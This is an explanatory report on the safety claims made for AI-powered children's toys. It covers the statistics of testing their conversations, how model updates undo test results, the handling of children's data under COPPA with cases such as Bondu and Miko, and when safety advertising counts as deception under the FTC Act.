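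### What a clean test can show

Suppose a toy maker holds *n* test conversations with a toy, and the toy says nothing unsuitable. Let *p* be the toy's failure rate, the share of all conversations like these in which it says something unsuitable. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

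A toy that failed in 5% of conversations would have about one chance in five million of getting through 300 without a failure, so a clean run of 300 all but rules out a rate that high. A toy that failed in 1% would have a chance of 4.9%. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is called the 95% upper limit, and it solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05:

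*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For all but the smallest tests, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies it to a company with 10,000 toys in use, each having two conversations a day.

| Test conversations, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
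| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | One every five days |

A company could spend weeks testing a toy in 300 conversations and find no failures, and the toy could still say something unsuitable to 200 children a day. The toy may be much better than that, but 300 conversations are too few to show it.

If there is one failure in the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. A company that wants to support "fewer than 1 in 100,000" would then need about 474,000 conversations instead of 300,000. With more failures, the limit is proportionally closer to the observed rate. For example, 12 failures in 5,000 conversations is an observed rate of 0.24%, and the true rate could be as high as 0.39%.

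After a failure, a responsible company will fix the toy and test it again. It then has to start counting from zero, and it shouldn't keep trying new versions until one passes by chance. Suppose it tries 20 system prompts, each of which leaves the toy failing in 1% of conversations, and tests each prompt with 300 conversations. There is a 63% chance that at least one prompt gets a clean run. If the company ships that prompt and advertises "300 conversations, no failures", the count is accurate, but the toy still fails in 1% of conversations. The company can avoid this by choosing the prompt with one set of conversations and then testing its choice once on a new set.

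### Conversations like a child's

The limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so even 300,000 two-minute chats about dinosaurs without a failure are almost no evidence of what the toy will say half an hour into a conversation about death.

KIDBench is a reasonable starting point for a toy company's testing because Arif and colleagues tried to make its questions realistic. They took questions that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described children asking, in public posts on sites such as X and Reddit, and rewrote them for testing. A child psychologist and a second reviewer trained in psychology judged the scenarios representative of concerns that children may raise.

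Self-harm comes up as often in KIDBench as ordinary curiosity, so a model's overall failure rate on the benchmark isn't the rate a family would experience. The benchmark is also small for estimating that rate. If a model answered all 50 basic questions in a category well, the upper limit on its failure rate in that category would still be about 6%, even if the 50 were a random sample of what children ask. A perfect result on the 100 longer scenarios would give an upper limit of 3%.

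The test also has to use the toy as the company ships it. Arif and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes sense for comparing models. But a toy that runs at a higher temperature may give a terrible answer one time in 50, and a single run at zero will probably miss it. Typed questions also bypass the speech recognizer, so they miss failures like the Miko 3 mistaking its own name for a shooting game.

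Independent test conversations are harder to get than they seem. Suppose a company runs each of 30 scripts ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. If each script always goes well or always goes badly, the repeats add no evidence, and the upper limit is 9.5%, the same as for 30 conversations. In practice the repeats will differ somewhat, so the true limit lies between 9.5% and the 1% that 300 independent conversations would give.

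A company can make the same mistake by counting replies instead of conversations. If its 300 clean conversations contain 25 replies each, it has 7,500 clean replies, and 3/*n* gives an upper limit of 0.04% on the rate of bad replies. But bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations, as they did once Kumma started discussing sex. Suppose the toy goes wrong in 1% of conversations and gives ten bad replies each time. Then 0.4% of its replies are bad, ten times the supposed limit, and the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 conversations.

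### The grader's mistakes

Someone has to check each conversation for failures. People can read 300 conversations, but at five minutes each, 300,000 would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. A company that wants to claim a very low failure rate will have to use an AI model to grade most of them, and the model will miss some failures.

Suppose testing detects 80% of failures. A toy that fails in a share *p* of conversations then appears to fail in 0.8*p* of them. If *n* conversations show no failures, the upper limit on the apparent rate is 3/*n*, so the limit on the true rate is 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*. After 300 clean conversations, that limit is about 1.25% instead of 1%. To support "fewer than 1 in 100,000", the company now needs 375,000 clean conversations.

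That penalty is modest, but the calculation assumes the company knows its grader's catch rate. The company could measure the rate by mixing 100 known failures into the test. If the grader catches 80 of them, its true catch rate could be as low as about 72%, which would raise the limit for 300 conversations to about 1.4%.

A bigger problem is that the grader's misses won't be random. Like a filter, a grader can overlook a whole kind of harm, such as manipulation, and grading more conversations won't fix that. The planted failures won't expose the gap either if the people who chose them overlooked the same kind of harm.

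Choosing a strict grader is not a complete answer. Arif and colleagues compared seven AI models as possible judges on 100 pairs of questions and replies, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave lower scores on average than the other six. They chose it for its consistency, valid outputs and cost, and were careful not to treat its strictness as evidence of accuracy. (A teacher who takes a mark off every essay can still miss the plagiarized one.)

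A grader also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, a test of 300,000 will produce about 300 false flags for people to review. The reviewers will probably know that a single confirmed failure would invalidate the advertised figure, and many of the flagged conversations will be debatable. So the company should define what counts as unsuitable before the test starts, and have people with no stake in the result decide the hard cases.

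### One in 100,000

On September 18, 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas medical AI company, over advertising an error rate this low, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

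According to the Texas Attorney General's announcement, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions a critical hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number written as a percentage.

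The attorney general, Ken Paxton, said that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that Texas relied on its general consumer protection law, so it didn't need a special law on AI. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. The company signed an assurance of voluntary compliance that required disclosures but no payment. The settlement therefore didn't establish the true error rate.

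If each summary counts as one trial, then under the 3/*n* rule Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support its claim. Checking each one against the patient's records, at ten minutes a summary, would have taken one reviewer 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. An AI grader would have been faster, but Pieces would then have had to measure how many severe hallucinations the grader missed.

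The definition of "severe" matters as much as the error rate. A company can lower its rate of severe errors without improving the product by narrowing the definition, for example by counting a wrong dose but not a wrong date. A toy maker that advertises a rate of "critical" mistakes could do the same, so it has to publish its definition with the rate.

It would be a pity if companies avoided numbers and went back to words like "safe", because a defined number gives customers something to check. A hospital can compare a sample of summaries with its own records, but parents have no similar way to check a toy maker's figure. The toy maker therefore has to explain in more detail how it got that figure.

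### Why a good result expires

A test result applies to one combination of model version, system prompt, filters and settings, and all of these can change after the sale.

Providers retire old models. In 2026, Duke University's computing office told people who had built applications on its AI service to stop using gpt-5.1-chat and six other models by July 23 (Duke OIT, 2026). Two newer models, gpt-5.2-chat and gpt-5.3-chat, would be retired on August 10. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only in November 2025. If a toy maker had faced the same dates, a bear that it tested on GPT-5.1 and sold for Christmas would have needed a new model by late July, well within a one-year warranty.

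Duke also offered a way to avoid such interruptions and reduce the need for future updates: an application can request "duke-current" instead of a particular model. This is convenient for a homework tool, but for a toy it replaces one problem with another. A toy that requests a fixed version will stop talking unless the company acts before the retirement date. A toy that requests "duke-current" will keep talking, but with a model that the company may never have tested.

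A company can avoid both outcomes by testing the replacement while the old version is still available. *UT Spark* describes how the University of Texas does this for its own AI service. Staff evaluate each new model before releasing it, then remove the oldest one, so two versions are always in use. The university accepts that its users may get new models later than the public.

A provider may also update its service without telling the deployer, which is harder to manage. The deployer can watch for such changes by holding, say, 300 new test conversations with the live toy every day. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the deployer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that day. If the update raises the rate only to 0.1%, the daily chance is 26%, and it takes ten days of testing to reach 95%. By then, the deployer's 10,000 toys would have had about 200 bad conversations.

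The deployer's own improvements can also invalidate an old test result. When Arif and colleagues added the hints that raised models' scores on KIDBench, the share of replies with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. A toy maker that rewrites its prompt to make the toy gentler, and then retests only for gentleness, could miss a similar rise in errors.

### Which bear passed?

Kumma went through several of these changes within a year. FoloToy halted sales in November 2025, then resumed them after what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company's web portal by then offered owners GPT-5.1. Landymore suspected that most of the overhaul came from replacing GPT-4o, the old default, with the newer model, but couldn't establish which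 model the bear now used by default.

A week is enough time to find an obvious fault, but it doesn't allow much testing by hand. One person holding 20-minute conversations for eight hours a day would finish 168 in a week. If none of them showed a fault, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.8%. Ten people could lower it to about 0.18%. FoloToy was also changing the bear's safeguards that week, and conversations held before the last change don't count. Simulated conversations would have been much faster, and FoloToy may have used them.

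The repair seems to have helped. PIRG found in December 2025 that the bear no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It was less clear which model the bear was running on. Particle News' *AI teddy bear returns to sale as confusion grows* cites reports that FoloToy's website now named Coze, a service from China's ByteDance, while the portal listed OpenAI's models.

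Pendley writes that Kumma did well when PIRG retested the bear for its 2026 report, but that it was less clear than before which model the bear used. This limits what a buyer can conclude from the result, because nobody outside FoloToy can tell whether the bear on sale today is the same as the one that did well. A buyer who knew which model version PIRG had tested could check whether the bear still used it.

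### When a toy has to be tested again

A US federal rule, 16 CFR 1107.23, already requires makers of children's products, such as toys, to repeat some tests after a "material change" to a product's design, manufacturing process or parts. A change is material if a careful manufacturer would know that it could affect whether the product meets the applicable safety rules. The manufacturer must send an outside laboratory enough new samples to give "a high degree of assurance", as quoted in PocketLaw's *Material change*, and then issue a new safety certificate.

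The rule's approach to parts would suit AI models well. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes a new supplier and a different part from the same supplier among possible material changes. Switching a toy bear from an OpenAI model to a ByteDance model is like changing suppliers, and switching it from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is like using a different part from the same supplier.

But the rule probably doesn't cover a change that affects only what a toy says. It applies when a change could make the toy violate an existing children's product safety rule, and those rules deal with physical hazards such as small parts and lead. A software update that made a battery overheat might well require new tests, but one that made the bear talk about knives would not, unless some safety rule covered conversation. Under the rule, manufacturers must also work out which safety rules apply by examining the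 product "as received or assembled by the consumer" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). That works for a toy such as a wooden train, which changes little after the parent opens the box.

The sampling would also need to change. A laboratory testing for lead takes several units because they may differ. Ten thousand bears connected to one server all share the same model, so the laboratory would learn little from testing more bears and would need to hold more conversations with one of them instead.

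Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, wants to extend the principle to software. Pendley argues that if a manufacturer changed the material of a stuffed animal, few people would question checking the new material, and that software controlling what a toy says to a child should be treated the same way. Pendley would require a fresh evaluation before a company switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or changes its filters. The manufacturer would arrange and pay for the tests with the model supplier's cooperation, and an independent evaluator would assess significant changes.

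The analogy is good, and if anything it understates the case. A manufacturer knows when it has bought different fabric, but it may not know when its provider has altered a model. Pendley's three examples are all changes the manufacturer makes itself. To cover the provider's changes as well, the provider would have to announce every change that could affect replies, or the manufacturer would have to keep testing the toy after release.

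The obvious objection is cost. Suppose a retest uses 3,000 conversations and a person earning $30 an hour takes five minutes to read each one. The reading costs $7,500, which is 75 cents a toy for a company with 10,000 toys in use and $15 a toy for a company with 500. Five retests in a year would cost the smaller company $75 a toy, when Kumma sells for $99. Small companies pay much more per toy because the size of the test depends on the failure rate the company wants to claim, not on how many toys it has sold.

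Federal law requires agencies to review rules that have a significant economic impact on many small businesses and to consider whether they can reduce the burden. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* reviewed the existing testing rule for this reason. Conversation tests would add to the burden that small toy makers already carry from ordinary toy tests.

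Delay is a stronger objection, at least for filters. If a company discovers that its bear is telling children where to find bleach, it should block those answers immediately, without waiting for an independent evaluation. An exception for urgent fixes would solve this, provided the company tested the fix afterwards and withdrew its old figures until then. The company could also turn off the chat until the tests were done.

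The cost objection is weaker as a defense of advertising, because nobody has to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A small company can hold 300 test conversations and report only that result. Brands that sell the same white-label toy could share the cost of one test if their toys also used the same prompt, filters and model. AI graders can do much of the reading if people check a sample of their work. A company that can't afford to retest after each change can still sell its toy without a safety figure, but it shouldn't keep advertising the figure from a version it no longer sells.

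For a company that has done the work, an honest measured claim might read like this:

"In November 2026, we tested this bear (software 4.2, using the model version named on our website) in 3,000 half-hour English conversations with simulated children aged 5 to 7. Our grader, which catches about 80% of known failures, found no reply that broke our published rules. The true failure rate in conversations like these could still be as high as 1 in 800. If the model, instructions or filters change, we will withdraw this figure until we have tested the bear again."

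## What can be promised about children's data

A toy maker can check some claims about children's data in an afternoon, because it only has to find out whether a server holds a recording, while even a modest claim about what its toy says takes thousands of test conversations to support. But several companies can end up with copies of a single question from a child, and the toy maker can search only its own systems.

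### Where the recording goes

Suppose a six-year-old called Maya tells her Curio toy that her dog is ill. The toy sends her words over Wi-Fi to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI model composes the reply, according to Spielwarenmesse's *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games*. Along the way, software transcribes her speech. Curio says it then deletes the recording and keeps the transcript for 90 days. Maya's parents can read the transcript in Curio's app.

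By that account, three companies handle Maya's words: Curio, Microsoft and OpenAI. Curio also gets parents' consent through Kids Web Services, an Epic Games business that mainly needs details about the parents.

Published accounts of Curio's suppliers don't match. According to *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, PIRG reported in December 2025 that Curio's privacy policy named Kids Web Services, Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services and OpenAI. Oman Observer found OpenAI and Perplexity AI in the policy. Curio's *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?* names only Kids Web Services and Azure, and criticizes companies that hide behind "a vague 'our partners' line". The same paragraph mentions a "third-party AI service" without naming it, though that supplier presumably receives the text of every conversation. Curio may have changed suppliers between these accounts, but parents can't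 tell from them who receives what their children say today.

Miko tells parents even less. PIRG found that Miko's policy allowed the company to share data with game developers, business partners, service providers, affiliates and advertising partners, but didn't name them.

The model provider may receive much more than the child's latest question. Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, describes a security flaw in toys from Bondu, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Bondu's server prepared a prompt that included earlier conversations and the child's profile. The profiles held children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, likes and dislikes, and goals that parents had set.

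A deployer can send the model less personal data, for example by giving Maya's age instead of her birth date and replacing her name with a nickname. But it can't reliably remove everything personal, because Maya may say her full name or her school's name in the middle of a story.

### Four promises and who has to keep them

| Promise | Who has to keep it | How the toy maker can check | What can make it false |
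|---|---|---|---|
| "We never store recordings" | The toy maker, cloud host and speech service | Search its own storage for a test recording; read the suppliers' retention terms | Backups and error logs |
| "We never share data" | The toy maker and every company with code in the toy or app | Record what the toy, app and server send, and where | Renting a model, which requires sending it the child's words |
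| "Parents can delete everything" | Every company that holds a copy | Delete a test account, then search for its contents; get written confirmation from suppliers | Suppliers' logs and court orders |
| "We don't use conversations for training" | The toy maker, speech service and model provider | Inspect its own training data; read the suppliers' contracts | A supplier that breaks its contract, or a setting that permits training |

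A company that rents its model can't honestly tell parents that it never shares conversations. It could say, "We send your child's words to Microsoft and OpenAI so that the toy can answer, and to nobody else." To keep that statement true, it would have to update it before changing suppliers.

A promise to delete recordings also covers less than parents may think. Deleting the recording of Maya prevents anyone from using it to clone her voice, a risk that Murray and colleagues describe. But if the company keeps the transcript, anyone who gets it can still read what she said about her dog.

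Curio promises that it never uses conversations to train its AI, "period". It can keep that promise for any model it trains itself. Spielwarenmesse reports that Curio analyzes the transcripts to make improvements. Both statements can be true, since an employee can read transcripts and reword the system prompt without training a model. But a parent may care about the reading as much as the training.

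The toy maker has to rely on its contract for assurance that the provider doesn't train models on children's conversations. It could plant an invented sentence in some test conversations and check whether later models can complete it. But a model can learn from text without being able to repeat it, so a negative result wouldn't prove much.

### What the provider keeps

Providers often keep logs of API traffic for a while to look for misuse. According to its developer documentation in 2025, OpenAI kept these logs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers could get "zero data retention", which excluded their content from the logs.

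Curio says its AI service "only holds onto data for the length of a single conversation". That doesn't match OpenAI's default retention policy in 2025. If the service is OpenAI's, Curio would need a special arrangement. If it reaches OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's terms matter too. Curio could make its claim much easier to check by naming the service and describing the arrangement.

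Courts can override deletion promises. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order affected API customers without a zero-retention agreement, and that its obligation to keep new data ended on September 26. If a toy maker on OpenAI's default terms had promised parents that their children's data would be deleted everywhere within 30 days, it could have broken that promise through no fault of its own.

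Keeping less data makes safety problems harder to investigate. If a parent reports that a toy gave dangerous advice, a provider that kept nothing can't check whether other children heard the same thing. The toy maker would need its own records, which is one reason Curio gives for keeping transcripts for 90 days. A company that promises both strict deletion and careful safety reviews has to decide how long it needs to keep data for those reviews.

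### What COPPA requires

COPPA applies to internet-connected toys as well as websites, as Curio's *What Is COPPA and How Does It Protect Kids Using AI Toys* explains. The law puts the main duties on the "operator" of an online service, which for an AI toy is usually the deployer. The operator must tell parents what it collects from children under 13 and how it uses the information. It must also get verifiable consent, using a method reasonably designed to confirm that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Parents can later review the data and have it deleted.

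The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule counts voiceprints and facial templates as personal information, so a company whose toy recognizes a child's face or voice generally needs a parent's consent.

Companies also need separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending Maya's question to the model provider is integral because the toy can't answer otherwise, but giving it to an advertiser isn't. Curio tells parents that companies need a separate signature to use a child's data for AI training. The FTC's statement covered only disclosing the data to a third party for training, which the FTC said isn't integral to a service and so needs separate consent.

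The rule's audio exception lets a company collect a child's voice to respond to a request without consent, if it deletes the recording immediately afterwards. The exception doesn't cover a toy that stores transcripts under a child's name for 90 days. Curio says it gets consent before collecting any data.

Under the amended rule, a company may keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected the data for, and never indefinitely. It needs a written retention policy with a deletion schedule. Miko's policy, as quoted in a letter from the U.S. Senate, allowed it to keep biometric data until three years after a customer last used the robot, so each use extended the period. If a child played with the robot from her fifth birthday to her eighth, Miko could keep the data until she turned 11. The senators asked why Miko needed to keep the data that long.

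Miko told NPR that its robots process all visual data on the device and never send it to the cloud. If that is true, the company's policy may allow more than the robots do. Parents can rely more easily on a company's promise about its practices if its policy sets the same limit.

The rule also requires a written security program suited to the sensitivity of the data. Before sharing children's data with a supplier, a deployer such as a toy maker must take reasonable steps to find out whether the supplier can protect it, and get written assurances that it will.

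### The code in Apitor's app

The Chinese company Apitor sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. It stated in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA, according to The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data*. On September 2, 2025, the US government filed a complaint alleging that Apitor had let another company collect children's precise locations without parental consent, according to Perkins Coie's *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*.

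The free app that children used to control Apitor's robots included JPush, a software development kit (a package of ready-made code for building into apps) from another company, Jiguang. Android users had to turn on location sharing before they could use the app and connect the robot. The FTC alleged that Jiguang could then collect their location data and use it for any purpose, including advertising. The data went to Jiguang's servers in China, according to Law360's *Privacy Lessons From FTC Settlement With Chinese Toymaker*.

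Apitor's settlement requires it to notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting children's data, and to delete what it collected without consent (Department of Justice, *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*, 2025). The court suspended the order's $500,000 civil penalty because Apitor couldn't pay. *FTC Hits Chinese Toy Maker For Gathering Kids' Location Data* (Grande, 2025) adds that Apitor agreed to ensure that its vendors follow the rules too.

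Because Apitor settled, the government never had to prove its allegations at trial. Law360 notes that the FTC's complaint gave few details of its reasoning. But the FTC clearly said that companies must notify parents and get their consent "even if the data is collected by a third party".

Apitor's robots weren't chatbots, but AI toys usually have apps too, and their makers may add other companies' code to count users, report crashes or send notifications. Apitor could have checked for the problem by running its app on an Android phone and recording the phone's network traffic. Even if encryption had hidden the contents, the connection to Jiguang's servers would probably have been visible.

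With an AI toy, parents or outside testers can use the same method to see that the toy contacts its maker's server, but not where the server sends the child's words next. The toy maker can record that step, but it can't see what the model provider does with the words.

### Transcripts open to anyone with a Google account

In January 2026, a neighbor asked Thacker whether the two Bondu toys she had ordered for her children were safe. Bondu had a safety section on its website and advertised two certifications. About 30 minutes into an inspection, a colleague of Thacker's found a web page with a "Login with Google" button. Signing in with an ordinary Google account opened Bondu's administration console.

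The console gave the researchers access to the children's profiles and the transcript of every conversation children had with the toys, tens of thousands of sessions. Anyone who signed in could also restart the toys or update their firmware. A separate flaw let the researchers retrieve a child's profile by guessing an ID number.

They emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 p.m. and contacted its chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. At 6:44 p.m. they sent the chief executive a full report, and Bondu took the console down ten minutes later. By the next day, it had fixed the other flaws they reported. Bondu said its access logs showed that nobody else had got in without permission. Thacker praised the company's response and its practice of automatically deleting audio recordings after a set time. Senator Maggie Hassan later demanded answers from the company (Axios, *Senator presses AI toy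 company on child data privacy*, 2026).

Even without the flaw, Bondu's whole team could read the conversations because they shared customer support work. That was more people than parents might have guessed. Encryption wouldn't have helped much, because a console has to decrypt transcripts to display them. A company's claim that it encrypts everything can therefore be true even when strangers can read a child's conversations.

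### The robot's half of the conversation

Miko exposed only what its robots said. Staff for Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded a Miko 3's network traffic and found what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies, which anyone could download. In their letter of February 11, 2026, the senators estimated that the replies came from thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations going back to December 2025. Miko had earlier promised the senators that it practiced data minimization, meaning that it collected and kept no more data than necessary.

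The replies often included names and details of conversations, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Miko took the replies down after receiving the letter.

A company that promises to delete a child's conversations with a toy has to delete the toy's replies too, including any audio files created to speak them. Those replies can reveal what the child said. If the toy says, "I'm sorry your dog is ill, Maya," a stranger who gets hold of that reply learns Maya's name and that her dog is ill, even if the company has deleted every recording of her voice.

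The faults at Bondu and Miko were basic, and people without inside access found them. A security test before launch is therefore a reasonable minimum for any company that advertises privacy, though it wouldn't guarantee that no flaws remained. After the incident, Bondu began setting up a bug bounty program, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. A company can promise parents that it runs such a program and publish how quickly it fixes the reported flaws.

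### Toys that listen to the whole room

The toys that Murray and colleagues tested in 2025 listened in three ways. One toy listened while someone held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and recorded until ten seconds after the person stopped speaking. The third listened all the time, and surprised the researchers by joining a conversation nearby.

According to Daily Voice, PIRG reported in November 2026 that Curio's Grok and Ropet's robotic pet, the Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. Curio's statement that its toys listen only after someone turns them on is consistent with this, but parents may take it to mean that the toy listens only when their child is talking to it. Curio could tell them that the toy can hear everyone in the room until it switches off. This also matters for visiting friends, whose parents have probably never seen Curio's consent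 form.

The Kamomo also took unexpected photos of a researcher, even in Minor Mode, which Ropet says prevents it from taking new photos. Daily Voice included no response from Ropet or Curio. A software fault or a badly worded description could explain the photos. Either way, Ropet could have tested its claim by turning on Minor Mode, using the toy for a few days and looking for new photos.

Miko told NPR that each of its robots has a physical camera shutter. A shutter is a much firmer basis for a promise than Minor Mode, because when closed it blocks the camera whatever the software does, and parents can see whether it is closed. A software setting can stop working after an update, and at Bondu, a stranger who reached the console could have changed the toys' software.

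Microphones are harder to check by eye. Some switches cut the microphone's power, while others only mute it in software. An engineer can open the toy and check which kind it has. If the switch cuts the power, the toy maker can promise that it does, and the promise will hold for every toy built to the same design unless the switch breaks.

### Checking that deleted means deleted

A promise to delete data is also easier to test than a promise about what the toy will say. An auditor could create an account for an invented child, tell the toy "my purple walrus lives at number 4417", then delete the account. After the company's stated deadline, the auditor would search the databases, logs and backups for any mention of the walrus. If one turned up, the company would have to find out why and fix the fault.

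If an audit finds no trace of a child's deleted data, that is good evidence that deletion works for other children too, because the deletion program should follow the same steps for every account. Good answers to one child are weaker evidence about a model, because the model may answer the next child badly. The audit could still miss a copy in a place nobody thought to search, and the company should repeat it after changing its storage or suppliers. For the provider's copies, the auditor would usually have to rely on the contract and any independent audit the provider shares.

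Curio tells parents that they have "total control" over their child's personal information and chat history. A toy maker with suppliers on default terms could more safely say:

"When you delete a conversation, we erase it from our app within a day and from our backups within 30 days. Our AI supplier may keep a copy for up to 30 days to check for misuse. A court can order us or our supplier to keep it longer."

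No company can promise that it will never be hacked, and Curio acknowledges this. It says that email authentication currently protects parents' accounts and that it will probably add two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Until then, someone who broke into a parent's email could probably read up to 90 days of a child's conversations. Curio could limit the damage by keeping transcripts for only a week, but parents and its own safety reviewers would then have less time to notice a problem.

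## When a safety claim is unlawful deception

COPPA governs how a company handles a child's words, but it doesn't cover what the toy says back. The main federal law on promises about a toy's conversation is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and applies to talking toys in the same way as to other consumer products.

### How the FTC decides

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a company breaks the law if it makes a claim or leaves something out, and this is both likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled or that the company meant to mislead.

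The word "reasonably" gives companies some protection. In the policy statement's example, a baker isn't liable for advertising "Danish pastry" just because a few people think it all comes from Denmark. But if an ad has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. So if parents reasonably read "safe for ages 3+" as covering a toy's conversation as well as its small parts, the toy maker has to be able to support the claim for both.

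When a company aims an ad at children, the FTC considers how a child would understand it. Roscoe Starek, then an FTC commissioner, said in a 1997 speech that young children tend to take claims literally. If an ad shows a toy ballerina standing alone and twirling, they may reasonably think it can dance by itself. The year before, the FTC had made a toy company refund buyers of toy vehicles that seemed to drive and fly under their own power in its TV ads but were actually moved by hidden wires. A five-year-old may also believe an ad that calls a toy "your new best friend", even though an adult will read the phrase as a slogan.

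The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, so a toy maker can rarely argue that a safety claim was immaterial. Staying silent about safety doesn't fully protect a company either, because according to the policy statement, selling a product implies that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. The FTC hasn't tested that principle on what a toy says in conversation, but a bear sold for three-year-olds that tells them where to find bleach would be a plausible case.

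### Slogans, evidence and small print

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, such as "the cuddliest bear in the galaxy". But it refused to excuse a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase came with other inflated claims and would have made buyers think the antenna was better than its rivals. Parents take safety seriously, so a toy maker would have trouble defending "guaranteed safe" as puffery.

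A company that makes a factual claim also implies that it has evidence for that claim. Under its policy on substantiation, the FTC expects advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every factual claim, express or implied, before the ad runs. How much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For example, a toy that gives a wrong answer about bleach could seriously hurt a child, so its maker needs strong evidence for a safety claim. But because cost also counts, a small company that makes a modest claim may not need hundreds of thousands of test conversations.

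A company must have evidence for a safety claim before it makes the claim. If it advertises a toy bear as safe in November and first tests it in January, it broke the law in November, even if the results are excellent. The FTC may decide not to sue if the later results prove the claim true, but it won't wait while a company gathers evidence it should already have had. Approval from an industry's self-regulation group doesn't automatically protect an advertiser either, so a toy maker that displays a safety seal should still have its own evidence.

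Small print rarely makes an overstated safety claim lawful. Many people read only the headline, and the FTC warns that accurate text further down may not correct a false one. If a false claim draws a buyer in, the company may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. FoloToy's terms of service give no guarantee that the AI's output is appropriate, but a parent who bought Kumma because of the sales page might first see those terms when setting up the bear, if at all. A qualification works better as part of the claim, in print of the same size, such as "Filters block most unsuitable replies, but not all."

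### Three sentences on a box

**"Completely safe for kids"** is an express safety claim, so the FTC would presume that it is material. The company's best defense is that parents know that no product is completely safe, but the word "completely" weakens that defense. Even if parents took the claim to mean only "very safe", the company would need evidence for that meaning. No amount of testing can support the literal meaning. A company that rents its model and sells open-ended conversation shouldn't make this claim.

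A toy maker can easily prove the literal claim that its toy **"has a child-safety filter."** But a parent will reasonably infer that the filter is on when the toy arrives, suits the toy's age group, and usually works. The FTC expects companies to be aware of such reasonable implied meanings and to have evidence for them too. In tests by Liao and colleagues, general-purpose filters did badly on companion chatbots' replies. A toy maker that bought such a filter and never tested it on children's conversations would have no evidence for what parents take the claim to mean.

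An ad might say that an AI toy "passed our test of 5,000 conversations." When an ad cites tests, the FTC expects the company to have at least the evidence that the ad describes. So the company must have held 5,000 conversations, and it should have decided beforehand what counted as passing. If the toy gave unsuitable replies in 40 of those conversations and the company allowed a failure rate of up to 1%, "passed" would be true by the company's definition but would mislead nearly everyone else. Parents will also assume that the test conversations resembled a child's and that the toy on sale is the version that passed. The company can fix most of this by stating the number of failures, the date and the model version.

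### What the FTC has done about AI claims

Benesch's *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025) describes five cases that the FTC announced in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised easy income from AI-run online shops. Another was against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The fifth was against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews.

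A later case is much closer to an AI toy maker's situation. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor trained the model inside the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

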